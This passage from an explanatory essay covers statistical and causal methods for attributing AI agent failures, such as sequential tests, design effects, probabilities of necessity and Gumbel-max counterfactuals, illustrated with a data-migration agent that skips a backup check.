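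A single result therefore settles very little. Suppose she wants odds of 20 to 1 before reaching a verdict. If the agent does always skip the check, each episode raises the natural logarithm of the odds by an average of

0.3 × ln(3) + 0.7 × ln(0.78) ≈ 0.154

She needs to reach ln(20), or about 3.0, which takes about 3.0 / 0.154 ≈ 20 episodes. The true average is slightly higher because the last loss usually pushes the odds past 20. If the agent always runs the check, reaching 20 to 1 in its favour takes about 26 episodes.

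This method is the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed for quality control in factories. It lets the investigator check the odds after every episode and stop as soon as they are high enough. An agent that always runs the check has at most a one-in-20 chance of ever reaching odds of 20 to 1 against it. Bhardwaj adapts the test to AI agents, where every run costs money. Smaller differences take more runs to detect. By the formula he gives, detecting a drop in an agent's success rate from 90% to 80% takes about 54 runs on average, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 10% risk of missing the drop. His worked example gives 34, which doesn't match the formula.

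Results alone are even less useful for telling a habit from a slip. An agent that skips the check 80% of the time loses data in 26% of its runs, and one that skips it 2% of the time loses data in 10.4%. An investigator who sees only the results needs about 31 episodes to tell the first agent from the second at odds of 20 to 1. If the investigator can see whether the agent ran the check, a single re-run may be enough, because the first agent is 40 times as likely as the second to skip it.

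The figure of 40 applies only if there are just two possible skip rates. If the rate could be anything, the Wilson interval for it after one re-run with a skipped check is 21% to 100%. The likelihood calculation needs few runs because it relies on stronger assumptions, so an investigator who uses it should have a good reason for the rates she compares.

### Episodes chosen because they failed

One loss raises the probability that the agent follows the worse policy to 75% only if the investigator chose the episode without knowing its result. If she chose it because it failed, it is no evidence about the failure rate, since she would have picked a failure whichever policy the agent followed, as long as there was one to find.

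The strength of a failure as evidence depends on how many runs it came from. If the agent ran once and lost the data, that result is three times as likely under the worse policy. If she knows only that at least one of ten runs ended in a loss, that is just 1.5 times as likely under the worse policy (97% against 65%). With 50 runs, at least one loss is almost certain under either policy, so she learns practically nothing from hearing that one occurred. She needs to know both the number of losses and the total number of runs. Three losses in 50 runs would be evidence for the better policy, even though three ruined databases look damning on their own.

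Studying only failures also distorts how common an error seems. Among the failed runs of the agent that slips, about 6% contain a skipped check, compared with 2% of all its runs. The distortion can be much worse. If running the check always prevented a loss, every failed migration would contain a skipped check, whether the agent skipped it 80% of the time or 2%. A team could find the same error in all 100 failures it collected and still not know whether the error was a habit or a slip.

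To avoid this, the team can count skipped checks in a random sample of all migrations. If it kept every failure but only one in ten of the successes, it can count each recorded success ten times. Re-running the agent from just before the decision also works, because the new runs don't depend on how the original episode ended.

### Failures with a shared cause

All the calculations so far treat each run as separate evidence. Suppose a fault in one storage system ruins five migrations on the same night. Multiplying the odds by 3 for each loss gives 243 to 1 in favour of the policy that always skips the check. But because the losses share one cause, they count as roughly one loss, and the odds should be closer to 3 to 1.

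Statisticians estimate how much evidence related runs contain by dividing the number of runs by a design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of runs in each group and ρ is the correlation between runs in the same group. Every run counts in full if ρ is 0, but each group counts as a single run if ρ is 1. Even a weak correlation matters when groups are large. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives the example of test prompts written in groups of 25 from shared templates. With a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so 1,000 prompts provide about as much evidence as 290 independent ones.

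*Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026), a study of errors in notes that an agent writes for itself, had 360 runs based on 36 facts. The correlation between runs on the same fact was 0.077, which gives a design effect of 1.69. Detecting the difference of interest would therefore require 164 runs in each group instead of 97.

Repeated answers from one model can be far more alike. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), models rated the same item ten times, and on one benchmark the ten ratings were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. Adding more ratings hardly helps, because the equivalent number of independent ratings can never exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between ratings. At a correlation of 0.5, that limit is two.

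Re-runs of one migration also share a cause, because they all start from the same situation. Fifty re-runs can show whether the agent habitually skips the check in that situation, but they reveal much less about other migrations. In *Memphis* (2026), an agent worked through several versions of a simulated job, each with its own random seed. In all three rounds of testing, it gave up looking for lights in one version and used improvised stands in another. Someone who pooled all the versions might mistake each error for an occasional slip, when it may be a habit that particular circumstances bring out.

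If the correlation between runs of the same migration is 0.5, fifty re-runs of one migration provide about as much evidence about migrations in general as two independent runs. Ten re-runs of each of five migrations provide about as much as nine independent runs, and one run of each of fifty migrations provides as much as fifty. An engineer should re-run the same migration to explain why it lost a database, but spread her runs across as many databases as she can to decide whether to trust the agent with others.

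## How probable it is that the decision caused the failure

We can't know for certain whether the check would have saved the database, because the agent skipped it in the run that failed. But replays failed 30% of the time after skipping the check and 10% of the time after running it, so the probability that the check would have prevented the loss is at least two thirds.

### Necessity and sufficiency

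Judea Pearl gave the question its standard form in 1999, and Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, worked out how far data can answer it. Let X be 1 if the agent skips the check and 0 if it runs the check. Let Y be 1 if the company loses data and 0 if it doesn't. Y₁ is the result that would follow if someone forced the agent to skip, and Y₀ is the result that would follow if someone forced it to check. The definitions are:

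probability of necessity: PN = P(Y₀ = 0 | X = 1, Y = 1)

probability of sufficiency: PS = P(Y₁ = 1 | X = 0, Y = 0)

probability of necessity and sufficiency: PNS = P(Y₁ = 1 and Y₀ = 0)

A failure investigation needs the probability of necessity (PN). Among migrations where the agent skipped the check and the company lost data, PN is the share that a check would have saved. It is therefore the probability that a failure meets the lawyers' but-for test. The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the share of migrations that went well after a check but would have failed without one, out of all those that went well after a check. The probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) is the share of all migrations that would fail if the agent skipped the check and succeed if it didn't.

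A high PN doesn't make a decision faulty. The poker player's losing bet has a PN of 1, and it was still the right bet.

### Why a perfect experiment leaves a range

In the example from Dawid and colleagues, the chance that the medicine cured Ann could be anything from 1/2 to 1. Each child either takes the medicine or doesn't, so nobody sees both results for the same child. A larger trial would measure the recovery rates with and without the medicine more precisely, but it wouldn't show how many children recover only if they take it.

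The same problem affects the migration. Every migration is one of four kinds, depending on what would happen after each choice. The table gives two mixtures of these kinds.

| Kind of migration | Result after skipping | Result after checking | Mixture A | Mixture B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doomed | Loss | Loss | 10% | 0% |
| Saved by a check | Loss | Data survive | 20% | 30% |
| Harmed by a check | Data survive | Loss | 0% | 10% |
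| Safe | Data survive | Data survive | 70% | 60% |

In both mixtures, 30% of migrations lose the database when the agent skips the check and 10% do when it checks, so no number of forced runs could distinguish the two. But a check would have saved 20 of every 30 databases lost after a skip in mixture A, and all 30 in mixture B. The probability of necessity (PN) is therefore 0.67 in mixture A and 1 in mixture B.

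These are the extremes. The doomed migrations all fail after a check, so they can't make up more than 10% of the total, and they can't make up less than zero. The share that a check would save is whatever remains of the 30%, which is between 20% and 30%. If p₁ is the failure rate after skipping and p₀ the failure rate after checking, the same reasoning gives the general bounds:

max(0, 1 − p₀/p₁) ≤ PN ≤ min(1, (1 − p₀)/p₁)

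Tian and Pearl proved that these bounds are sharp, meaning that the same two rates cannot give narrower bounds without a further assumption. The formula applies when nothing influences both the choice and the result, for example when an engineer forces the choice. It also assumes that the audited migration is a typical member of the group that supplied the rates.

If the company lost data in only 15% of migrations after a skipped check, the lower bound would be 1 − 10/15, or 0.33, and the upper bound would still be 1. The upper bound falls below 1 only when the two failure rates add up to more than 100%. If a difficult migration fails 80% of the time without the check and 60% of the time with it, PN lies between 0.25 and 0.50. The engineer can then say there is at most a 50% chance that skipping the check caused the loss.

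For the original rates, PNS is between 0.20 and 0.30. Dividing by 0.90 gives a PS between about 0.22 and 0.33, so most migrations that succeed with a check would also have succeeded without one. Even so, skipping the check was probably necessary for this loss. A manager who remembers only the many times skipping a check did no harm may underestimate the chance that it caused this loss.

### Monotonicity and the doubling of risk

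Mixture A contains no migrations that a check would harm. This is the monotonicity assumption, which epidemiologists also call "no prevention": skipping the check never prevents a loss. Under this assumption, PN takes a single value:

PN = 1 − p₀/p₁ = 1 − 1/RR

RR is the relative risk, the failure rate after skipping divided by the failure rate after checking. Here it is 3, so PN is 0.67. Epidemiologists often report this quantity as the fraction of cases that an exposure caused. Tian and Pearl object that this interpretation is valid only if monotonicity holds and there is no confounding, and that epidemiologists rarely state either assumption. Without monotonicity, the formula gives the lower bound on PN.

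Courts have turned the formula into a rule, because a civil claim usually succeeds if causation is more probable than not, and PN must exceed 0.5 whenever the relative risk exceeds 2. *Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution* (Zhang, Wang and Miao, 2025) cites litigation over silicone breast implants in which a federal court in California required a "doubling of the risk" to prove that an implant had caused a particular woman's illness. In an example from *New bounds for the Probability of Causation in Mediation Analysis* (Murtas, Dawid and Musio, 2016), 30% of patients die after taking a drug, compared with 12% of those who don't take it. The relative risk is 2.5, so if a patient took the drug and died, the probability that the drug caused the death is at least 0.60, which is enough to support a claim by the patient's family.

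A relative risk below 2 doesn't rule out causation. When the agent loses data in 15% of runs after skipping the check and 10% after checking, the relative risk is 1.5, but PN could still be as high as 1. These rates therefore don't establish whether skipping the check probably caused the loss.

PN can be high even for a treatment that lowers the overall risk. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a treatment cuts the rate of a bad outcome from 80% to 10% in one half of the population and raises it from 10% to 40% in the other, so the overall rate falls from 45% to 25%. Four in five of the treated people who suffer the outcome come from the half that the treatment harms. PN is at least 0.75 in that half, so it is at least 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.60 among all treated people who suffer the outcome.

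Monotonicity can fail for an agent because precautions have side effects. Suppose the backup check delays some transfers past the maintenance window, and orders that customers place during those transfers are lost. If 4% of all migrations fail this way but would have succeeded without the check, then only 6% are doomed with or without it, because 10% still fail in total when the agent checks. The check would then save 24% of all migrations, out of the 30% that fail without it, so PN is 24/30 = 0.80.

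When the overall loss rates are fixed, PN rises as the check itself causes more of the losses that follow it. Fewer migrations would then have ended in a loss whatever the agent did, so skipping the check must have caused more of the losses that followed a skip. An investigator who wrongly assumes monotonicity will therefore understate the probability that the decision caused the failure.

Dawid and colleagues note that monotonicity is hard to justify because it concerns pairs of results that nobody observes together. Data can sometimes refute it. If the loss rate is higher with the check than without it in some group of migrations, such as those with a short maintenance window, the check must harm some migrations in that group. Finding no such group is only weak evidence that monotonicity holds. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) uses these bounds to estimate how necessary one skill is to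 a model's success at a larger task. It does not assume monotonicity in the reasoning of language models, and so reports only a lower bound.

### When individual risk is itself random

Sorting migrations into four kinds assumes that each migration has a definite result for each choice, even if nobody knows it. In 1989 the epidemiologists James Robins and Sander Greenland examined the probability of causation without that assumption. An exposure may only raise a person's risk, so that the outcome still depends on chance. Nobody is then "doomed" or "safe" beforehand, and it becomes unclear what PN measures.

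Suppose all migrations are exactly alike at the moment of choice. Each has a 30% chance of failing after a skipped check and a 10% chance after a check, and pure luck settles the result later. If a migration fails after a skip, the probability that a check would have saved the data depends on how the luck in the two cases is related. It is 0.90 if the two are independent, 0.67 if any luck that would ruin a checked migration would also ruin an unchecked one, and 1 if luck that would ruin a checked migration would never ruin an unchecked one. All three possibilities produce the same failure rates.

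Tian and Pearl respond by limiting where the probabilities apply. They treat the probabilities as measuring ignorance about conditions that are fixed but unknown, such as the physical state of a device or a patient's genes. This is less reasonable for an economy, where outside shocks keep arriving, and it fails for quantum events. A migration involves both fixed unknowns and changing conditions. Whether the backup was usable was already settled when the agent chose, but the network traffic the transfer met depended on the choice, because a check would have delayed the transfer and exposed it to different traffic.

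The range of 0.67 to 1 is still valid despite the objection, because it covers every way the luck could carry over from one choice to the other. But the objection does mean that better measurements may never narrow the range to a single number. That requires an explicit model of which luck the two choices share, which the next section discusses.

### Confounding in an agent's logs

So far the two rates have come from forced runs. Shah's software can produce these, but an investigator may have only ordinary logs, in which the agent made its own choices. Rates from those logs are misleading if something influenced both the choice and the result, which statisticians call confounding.

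Suppose a different agent tends to run the check when a database looks fragile. In 100 migrations, it skips the check in 80, of which 24 fail, and runs it in 20, of which four fail. The logged failure rates are 30% and 20%, so the relative risk is 1.5 and the simple formula gives a lower bound of 0.33. But the agent mostly checked the hardest cases. When an engineer forces the check in every migration, only 10 in 100 fail.

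Four of those 10 failures belong to the 20 migrations the agent would have checked anyway, so the other six belong to the 80 it would have skipped. Without the check, 24 of those 80 failed. A check would therefore have saved at least 18 of the 24, and PN is at least 0.75. In symbols, the corrected lower bound is:

PN ≥ [P(Y = 1) − P(Y₀ = 1)] / P(X = 1 and Y = 1)

Here that is (0.28 − 0.10)/0.24 = 0.75. The formula needs the overall failure rate from the logs and the failure rate from forced checks. Under monotonicity it gives the exact value of PN. The corrected upper bound is the smaller of 1 and

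[P(Y₀ = 0) − P(X = 0 and Y = 0)] / P(X = 1 and Y = 1)

Confounding can also exaggerate the decision's role. If the agent instead ran the check mainly on easy databases and only one of its 20 checked migrations failed, the simple formula would give 0.83. With the same 10% failure rate under forced checks, the corrected lower bound would be (0.25 − 0.10)/0.24, or about 0.63.

Tian and Pearl illustrate this with an invented lawsuit over a drug. In a randomised trial, 16 of 1,000 patients die with the drug and 14 of 1,000 die without it. The manufacturer argues that the drug hardly matters, and the trial alone puts the lower bound on PN at only 0.125. Among patients who choose for themselves, two of 1,000 users die and 28 of 1,000 non-users die. At the trial's death rate without the drug, 28 of these 2,000 patients would die if none took it. The non-users already account for all 28 deaths, so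 neither of the two users who died would have died without the drug, and PN is 1. Tian and Pearl contrived the numbers and ignored sampling error, but the example shows that combining ordinary records with an experiment can determine PN when the experiment alone cannot.

If an agent samples its actions, comparing runs with exactly the same input avoids confounding, because the random draw that selects the action is independent of the state of the backup. Chance alone determines which of these runs skip the check, as in a randomised trial. The logged rates for that input are therefore as good as the rates from forced runs.

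This depends on the log containing everything the model received. If the agent also read an unlogged memory file that described the storage as unreliable, that file could have both influenced the choice and indicated a higher risk. Pooling runs with different inputs reintroduces confounding for the same reason. Logs may also miss some kinds of input more often than others. Pakhomov and Nijkamp's *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* located the point where an agent first met an attack for 97% of attacks delivered through an outside service, but only 69% of those delivered through files, memory or tool descriptions. A comparison of the two routes would partly reflect how well the logs recorded each one.

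The random draw that picks the agent's action may not be independent of the environment. In a simulator, the agent's choices and the tool failures may come from the same stream of random numbers. On a hosted service, heavy traffic could both change the model's output, through batching, and slow the transfer. If the agent always makes the same choice on a given input, the logs contain no cases of the other action to compare, so the engineer has to force it.

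Ordinary logs aren't always worth collecting in addition to forced runs. Li and Pearl (2022), in *Probabilities of Causation*, calculated how much such records should narrow the bounds on PNS if every possible pattern in them were equally likely. The expected gain is greatest when both rates are near 50%. In their vaccine example, with rates of 53% and 48%, the records narrow the range from 0.05–0.52 to 0.33–0.41. At the migration's rates of 30% and 10%, their formula gives an expected rise in the lower bound of only 0.025. If the agent's choice is random given its input, the logs for that input only enlarge the sample.

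### Facts about the case

An investigator usually knows more about a failed migration than the agent's choice and the result. Suppose a storage fault is present in 25% of runs. With the fault, the company loses data 90% of the time if the agent skips the check and 10% of the time if the agent runs it. Without the fault, the company loses data 10% of the time either way. The overall rates are still 30% and 10%, but the bounds now depend on what the investigator learns about the storage.

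| Storage in the audited run | Loss rate after skipping | Loss rate after checking | PN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown | 30% | 10% | 0.67 to 1 |
| Fault present | 90% | 10% | 0.89 to 1 |
| Fault absent | 10% | 10% | 0 to 1 |

If the fault was present, skipping the check very probably caused the loss. If it was absent, the rates give no lower bound on PN. Assuming the check never ruins a migration (monotonicity) would make PN exactly zero. Without that assumption, the check might save some sound migrations and ruin equally many others, so PN could be anything.

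Knowing that such faults exist helps only if the investigator also finds out whether this run had one. Of the losses after a skipped check, 75% involve the fault, so the average lower bound is 0.75 × 0.89 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.67, the same as before. According to *Bottleneck strata for bounds on probabilities of causation* (Deja, 2026), averaging over groups raises the lower bound only if the decision increases the risk in some groups and reduces it in others. Zhang and colleagues' treatment, which harms half the population and helps the rest, meets that condition.

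The range for a particular case can lie entirely outside the range for the population. *Causes of Effects* (Mueller, Li and Pearl, 2021) gives a vaccine example in which trial data alone put the share of people whom the vaccine would save between 0.10 and 0.50. For people of one ancestry, the share is between 0.55 and 0.75, and for people of the other, it is at most 0.25. These figures are for PNS, but PN can shift in the same way. An investigator who quotes a population figure when a relevant fact about the case is on record may therefore be badly wrong.

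The fact must not be a consequence of the decision. The storage fault qualifies because it existed before the agent decided to skip the check. A failed restore afterwards doesn't qualify, because skipping the check may have caused it, so it needs the different treatment described below.

Replays from a snapshot reflect every fact the snapshot preserves. If the snapshot includes the storage fault, the engineer will measure rates of 90% and 10% even without knowing that the fault exists.

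If she has only logs, she has to choose which facts to use. Kuroki and Cai (2012), in *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"*, calculate bounds within groups of similar cases and then average them. According to Deja, applying this to a study of 192 breast cancer patients lowered the upper bound on PNS from 0.237 to 0.168. But the groups soon become too small as more facts are used. Deja cites a simulation with 15 yes-or-no facts and ten million cases, in which only 529 of the 32,768 possible combinations appeared more than 1,300 times in both required samples. Deja's own method merges similar cases into a few groups. In simulations with 1,500 cases, it narrowed the bounds 80% to 85% as much as using all the facts would have.

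### Intermediate steps in a trace

An agent's trace also records what happened between the decision and the failure. Dawid and colleagues found mathematically that it is mostly wrong to treat a record of every link between two events as proof that the first caused the second. Investigators in many fields make this assumption.

In a chain where each event affects only the next one, the first event caused the last only if every event along the way caused its successor. If separate chance influences act on each link, the probability of causation for the whole chain is the product of the probabilities for its recorded links. The lower bounds on these probabilities multiply in the same way.

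The method can also put a lower bound on the probability that a flaw in the migration agent's information caused the loss. In the earlier replay example, deleting a misleading log entry reduced the rate of skipped checks from 80% to 20%. The probability that the entry caused the skip is therefore at least 1 − 20/80 = 0.75, and the probability that the skip caused the loss is at least 0.67. If the entry can affect the data only through the agent's choice, the probability that the entry caused the loss is at least 0.75 × 0.67 = 0.50. An investigator who knew only that the entry was present and that the company lost data would compare the overall loss rates, 26% with the entry and 14% without it, and get a lower bound of 1 − 14/26 = 0.46, so seeing the skipped check in the trace raises the bound only slightly.

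Each additional confirmed step between cause and outcome narrows the range of probabilities by less. If Ann's recovery involved an endless series of similar steps and researchers confirmed them all, the range for the medicine would narrow only from 0.5–1 to 0.58–1. For the migration, the same kind of chain would raise the lower bound from 0.67 to about 0.82. Even a complete record does not rule out that a later event would have happened without the earlier one.

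Some steps are much more informative than others. Suppose that skipping the check leads the agent to overwrite the last good copy of the data in two runs out of nine, and that the agent never overwrites it after a check. Overwriting always causes a loss, and the company loses data in 10% of all other runs. Overall, it still loses data in 30% of runs after a skip and 10% after a check. If the trace shows that the agent overwrote the copy, PN is exactly 0.90, because without the skip the agent would not have overwritten it and the data would have survived nine times in ten. At these rates, no chain of recorded steps can give a lower bound on PN above 0.90.

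If the trace shows that the agent did not overwrite the copy, PN is zero, because skipping the check could cause the loss only through the overwriting. A missing step between a decision and a failure can rule the decision out as a cause, but finding every step generally can't prove that it was the cause. Dawid and colleagues compare this to a "hoop test", which a suspect has to pass to remain a suspect, as opposed to a smoking gun. Ruling out a decision this way is only as reliable as the investigator's knowledge that it could not have led to the failure by another route.

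Their work also helps an investigator decide which step to check when checking takes a lot of effort. They imagine a row of 121 dominoes in which each domino after the first has a 99.5% chance of falling if the previous one fell and a 0.5% chance if it didn't. If the first and last both fell, the probability that the first brought down the last is at least 0.461. Learning that the second domino fell raises this bound to 0.463, while learning that the middle one fell raises it to 0.501. In a long trace of similar steps, an investigator should therefore look first near the middle, not right after the suspect decision.

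Knowing how a process usually works is less useful than seeing what happened in the case. Murtas and colleagues proved that if the intermediate step wasn't observed in the case itself, knowing the mechanism never raises the lower bound on the probability that the decision caused the failure. It can reduce the upper bound, and in one of their examples the range narrows from 0.65–1 to 0.65–0.81.

Most agents' traces branch and rejoin, so a simple chain doesn't describe them. *Sharp bounds for posterior causal attribution given complete factual records* (Zhou and Sun, 2026) extends the method to any network of causes without loops, provided the investigator has a value for every variable. Its smallest example has a cause, one intermediate event and an effect, all of which occurred. The cause raises the chance of the intermediate event from 30% to 60%, and the intermediate event raises the chance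 of the effect from 20% to 80%. The probability that the cause produced the effect is then at least 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375, compared with a lower bound of 0.32 for someone who saw only the cause and the effect.

Zhou and Sun's larger example is a simulated reactor that shuts down after both a cooling valve fault and an abnormal mix of ingredients. The probability that repairing the valve would have prevented the severe shutdown is between 0.67 and 0.97, compared with between 0.12 and 0.22 for correcting the mix. These ranges don't overlap, so the valve fault was the more important cause, even though neither probability is known exactly. An investigator could compare two suspect decisions in one episode the same way.

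The method requires each step to have an independent source of chance, but one unreliable network can disturb several steps of a migration. Every variable must be recorded, because a missing one can make independent steps appear connected. The investigator also needs the probability of each event under conditions that didn't occur. A language model's choice at step 20 may depend on all the text from the previous 19 steps, and few teams could run enough replays to estimate what the model would have chosen after each alternative history. The method is most practical for a short sequence of well-defined events, such as the misleading entry, the skipped check and the loss.

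### Bounds from a limited number of runs

All these ranges assume that the failure rates are known exactly. Suppose the engineer has seen 10 losses in 100 replays with the check and 30 losses in 100 replays without it. The usual approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1.6 to 5.8 for the relative risk, so the lower bound on PN could be anywhere from 0.36 to 0.83. At the same loss rates, she would need roughly 265 replays of each kind to put the whole interval for that bound above 0.5.

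Zhang and colleagues developed confidence intervals for PN that allow for this uncertainty, use facts about each case and don't require monotonicity. In their simulations, where monotonicity was false, the new 95% intervals contained the true value at least 95% of the time. Intervals from two existing methods that assume monotonicity contained it in at most one simulated trial in a thousand. Larger samples didn't help those methods, because the intervals narrowed around the wrong value.

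They also applied the intervals to a trial of 233 patients who gargled with either sugar water or liquorice before having a breathing tube inserted. For patients who used sugar water and had a sore throat an hour and a half after reaching the recovery room, the probability that liquorice would have prevented it is at least 0.58, with 95% confidence. For sore throats at half an hour, the probability is at least 0.30 with the same confidence, although the estimated lower bound is 0.50. A sample of this size can show that causation is more likely than not when the effect is large, but not when it is moderate.

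The new intervals become unreliable if the decision makes little or no difference in a large share of cases. In the storage example, the check has no effect on the loss rate in the 75% of migrations without a fault. Zhang and colleagues suggest using broader groups when this is a concern. An engineer who can restore the state of the failed run can avoid the problem by replaying that run and applying the simple bounds.

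Adding detail to a case quickly reduces the number of records that match it. In Zhou and Sun's analysis of an American health survey, only 42 of 5,530 adults matched the combination of inactivity, poor diet, heart disease and severe hypertension history that they examined. They estimated a probability of at least 0.41 that changing both exercise and diet would have prevented the hypertension outcome, but the 95% interval ran from 0 to 1.

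Engineers often know part of how a system works, such as that a backup check can't affect the network, without having a full causal diagram. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) turns this knowledge into constraints on the possible mixtures of cases, which can narrow the bounds further. The basic definitions also treat data loss as all or nothing, so a migration that loses ten records counts the same as one that loses ten million. *Probabilities of Causation for Continuous Outcomes* (2026) extends the definitions to results measured on a scale. An investigator could then ask how probable it is that a check would have kept the loss below a given size, even if it could not have prevented the loss altogether.

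## What would have happened under the same luck

If migrations fail 30% of the time without the check and 10% with it, the probability of necessity (PN) for the skipped check lies between 0.67 and 1. To get a single number, an investigator must assume how the luck in the audited migration would have affected the same migration with the check. A structural causal model spells out that assumption. The investigator then uses the model to infer the random inputs from what happened, change the decision, and recompute the result with those inputs held fixed.

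### Two models that fit the same data

Let U be a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, that represents all the luck in a migration. If the agent skips the check, the company loses data when U is below 0.3. In the audited run the agent skipped the check and the company lost data, so U must have been below 0.3. The investigator now changes "skip" to "check" and keeps U the same. To recompute the result, she needs a rule for which values of U make a checked migration fail, and many rules give the known failure rate of 10%.

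If a checked migration fails when U is below 0.1, the check would have failed to save the data one time in three, because a third of the values below 0.3 are also below 0.1. PN is then 0.67. If a checked migration fails when U is above 0.9, the check would certainly have saved the data, because no value below 0.3 is in that range, and PN is 1. If it fails when U is between 0.25 and 0.35, PN is 0.83.

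The first two rules reproduce the two mixtures of migrations compared earlier. Forced runs and replays cannot distinguish these two rules, however many are done, because each run draws a new U.

Choosing a rule requires knowing how the check works. The below-0.1 rule suits a check that only reveals bad backups, while the above-0.9 rule suits one that prevents every ordinary loss but causes new ones, for example by delaying some transfers past the maintenance window.

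### Counterfactual stability and the Gumbel-max model

A migration can also end in more than two ways, such as a partial loss or a late finish, which leaves even more room for models to disagree. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) gives an example with four possible outcomes, where outcome 2 occurred.

| Outcome | Probability under the original action | Probability under the alternative | Ratio |
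|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 (observed) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 2.5 |

One way to model this is to divide the range from 0 to 1 into intervals, each as wide as one outcome's probability, and see which interval contains U. If the intervals run in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, then U was between 0.25 and 0.5. Under the alternative action, that interval belongs to outcome 3, so outcome 3 would have happened. If the order is 1, 2, 4, 3, the interval belongs to outcome 4, which would have happened instead. The order is arbitrary, and we can't use data to choose between the two.

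Outcome 3 is a strange answer because the alternative action makes it less likely and leaves outcome 2 as likely as before. Oberst and Sontag rule out such answers with a condition called counterfactual stability. A different outcome can replace the observed one only if the alternative action multiplies the different outcome's probability by a larger factor than the observed outcome's. In the table, only outcome 4 has a higher ratio than outcome 2, so the result would have been either 2 or 4.

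Their Gumbel-max model satisfies this condition. It gives every outcome a score and selects the highest:

score = log(probability of the outcome) + g, where g = −log(−log u)

The number u is random, between 0 and 1, and drawn separately for each outcome, and g is called Gumbel noise. This procedure reproduces any set of probabilities exactly. The counterfactual calculation keeps the noise fixed, so each score changes only by the logarithm of the ratio in the table. Another outcome can therefore replace the observed one only if its ratio is larger than the observed outcome's.

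Nobody observes the noise, so the investigator draws many sets of noise values that would have made outcome 2 win and recomputes the winner for each. In this example, outcome 4 replaces outcome 2 about 23% of the time.

Oberst and Sontag prove that counterfactual stability implies monotonicity when there are only two outcomes. The Gumbel-max model is counterfactually stable, so it gives a PN of 0.67 for the lost database.

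With three or more outcomes, counterfactual stability can allow results that it seems meant to exclude. Haugh and Singal (2022), in *Counterfactual Analysis in Dynamic Latent-State Models*, imagine a treatment that never makes a patient worse. Without it, the chances of a bad, better or best outcome are 20%, 30% and 50%. With it, they are 20%, 20% and 60%. Suppose an untreated patient has the "better" outcome. Treatment multiplies the probability of that outcome by 0.67 and leaves the probability of the bad one unchanged, so counterfactual stability allows that the same patient would have had the bad outcome if treated. The Gumbel-max model gives this impossible outcome a probability of about 6%. Haugh and Singal also show that other models satisfy the condition, so accepting it doesn't commit an investigator to Gumbel-max.

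### Choosing which episodes to review

Oberst and Sontag intended their model to help experts decide which episodes to examine more closely. They tested it on 1,000 simulated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The policy that treated these patients was designed using knowledge of how the simulator worked. It chose good actions, except that 5% of the time it took a random alternative. Patients went home once all four vital signs were normal and treatment had stopped, and died if three or more signs were abnormal at once.

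The researchers then removed glucose levels and diabetes from the records, built a model of the illness from what was left, and used it to train a new treatment policy. For each patient, they computed five counterfactual courses of treatment under the new policy and compared the most common result with what had actually happened. The cases to review were the roughly 10% of patients who had died but, according to the model, would probably have lived under the new policy.

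In one case, the new policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low. The model predicted a quick discharge because it had no information about glucose, and patients whose other three signs were normal usually went home when treatment stopped. In the simulator, the new policy performed worse than the original.

The counterfactuals were useful because they led reviewers to the flaw, but they overstated how well the new policy would have done. Someone who trusted them would have blamed a good policy for deaths that the new one might not have prevented. The calculation assumed that the learned model of the illness was accurate and that luck worked as in the Gumbel-max model. The review exposed the error in the illness model but couldn't test the assumption about luck.

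### The best alternative with a few changes

In a long episode, each step has its own luck, which the investigator infers from what happened at that step. A counterfactual run matches the original until the first changed action, because the same action in the same situation with the same luck gives the same result. After that, the two can diverge.

Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, look for the best alternative that differs from the original in at most k actions. Trying every combination would take too long, so they work backwards from the end. For each situation, they compute the best expected total reward over the remaining steps with c changes left. It is the larger of two values:

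- keep the original action: its reward now, plus the best expected reward afterwards with c changes left
- switch to the best other action: its reward now, plus the best expected reward afterwards with c − 1 changes left

The expected rewards use Gumbel-max probabilities, updated for what happened at each step of the original episode.

Tsirtsis and colleagues applied the method to records of 73 people with depression who had 10 to 20 weekly therapy sessions. An action was the theme a therapist chose for a session, and the reward was higher when the patient's symptoms were milder. Allowing three changes of theme improved the expected result by more than 3% for only a fifth of the patients, which suggests that most therapists had chosen nearly as well as they could. For one patient, the expected improvement was 9.5%. The method usually recommended replacing work on thought patterns with behavioural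 activation, which encourages patients to take up activities again, around the time the patient began to get worse. A psychologist who had worked on the original trial found this sensible. Tsirtsis and colleagues warn that the usefulness of such explanations depends crucially on the causal model they chose.

Finding a better alternative doesn't show that the original decision was flawed, because the search uses information about luck that the decision-maker couldn't have had. Tsirtsis and colleagues note that even actions chosen by the best possible policy can look suboptimal in retrospect. If the poker player with a 51% chance of winning loses, the search will recommend folding.

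### Dividing an effect among agents and the environment

Changing one action also changes how everyone responds to it. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) describes a clinician and an AI assistant who treat a simulated sepsis patient unsuccessfully. At step 10, the clinician accepted the AI's recommendation of mechanical ventilation. If the clinician had instead given drugs to raise blood pressure, treatment would have had an estimated 82% chance of success.

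To divide up this effect, the researchers suppose that the patient still receives the original treatment at step 10, but that the clinician and the AI later act as they would have if the treatment had been changed. This raises the probability of success by about 37 percentage points, or 45.6% of the total effect. The other 45 points come from the change in the patient's condition.

They then use Shapley values, which Shah applied to the steps of a run, to split the 37 points between the clinician and the AI. Measuring each one's effect separately would not work because the two effects often don't add up to the total. Across 8,728 alternative actions in the sepsis simulator, the discrepancy reached 95%.

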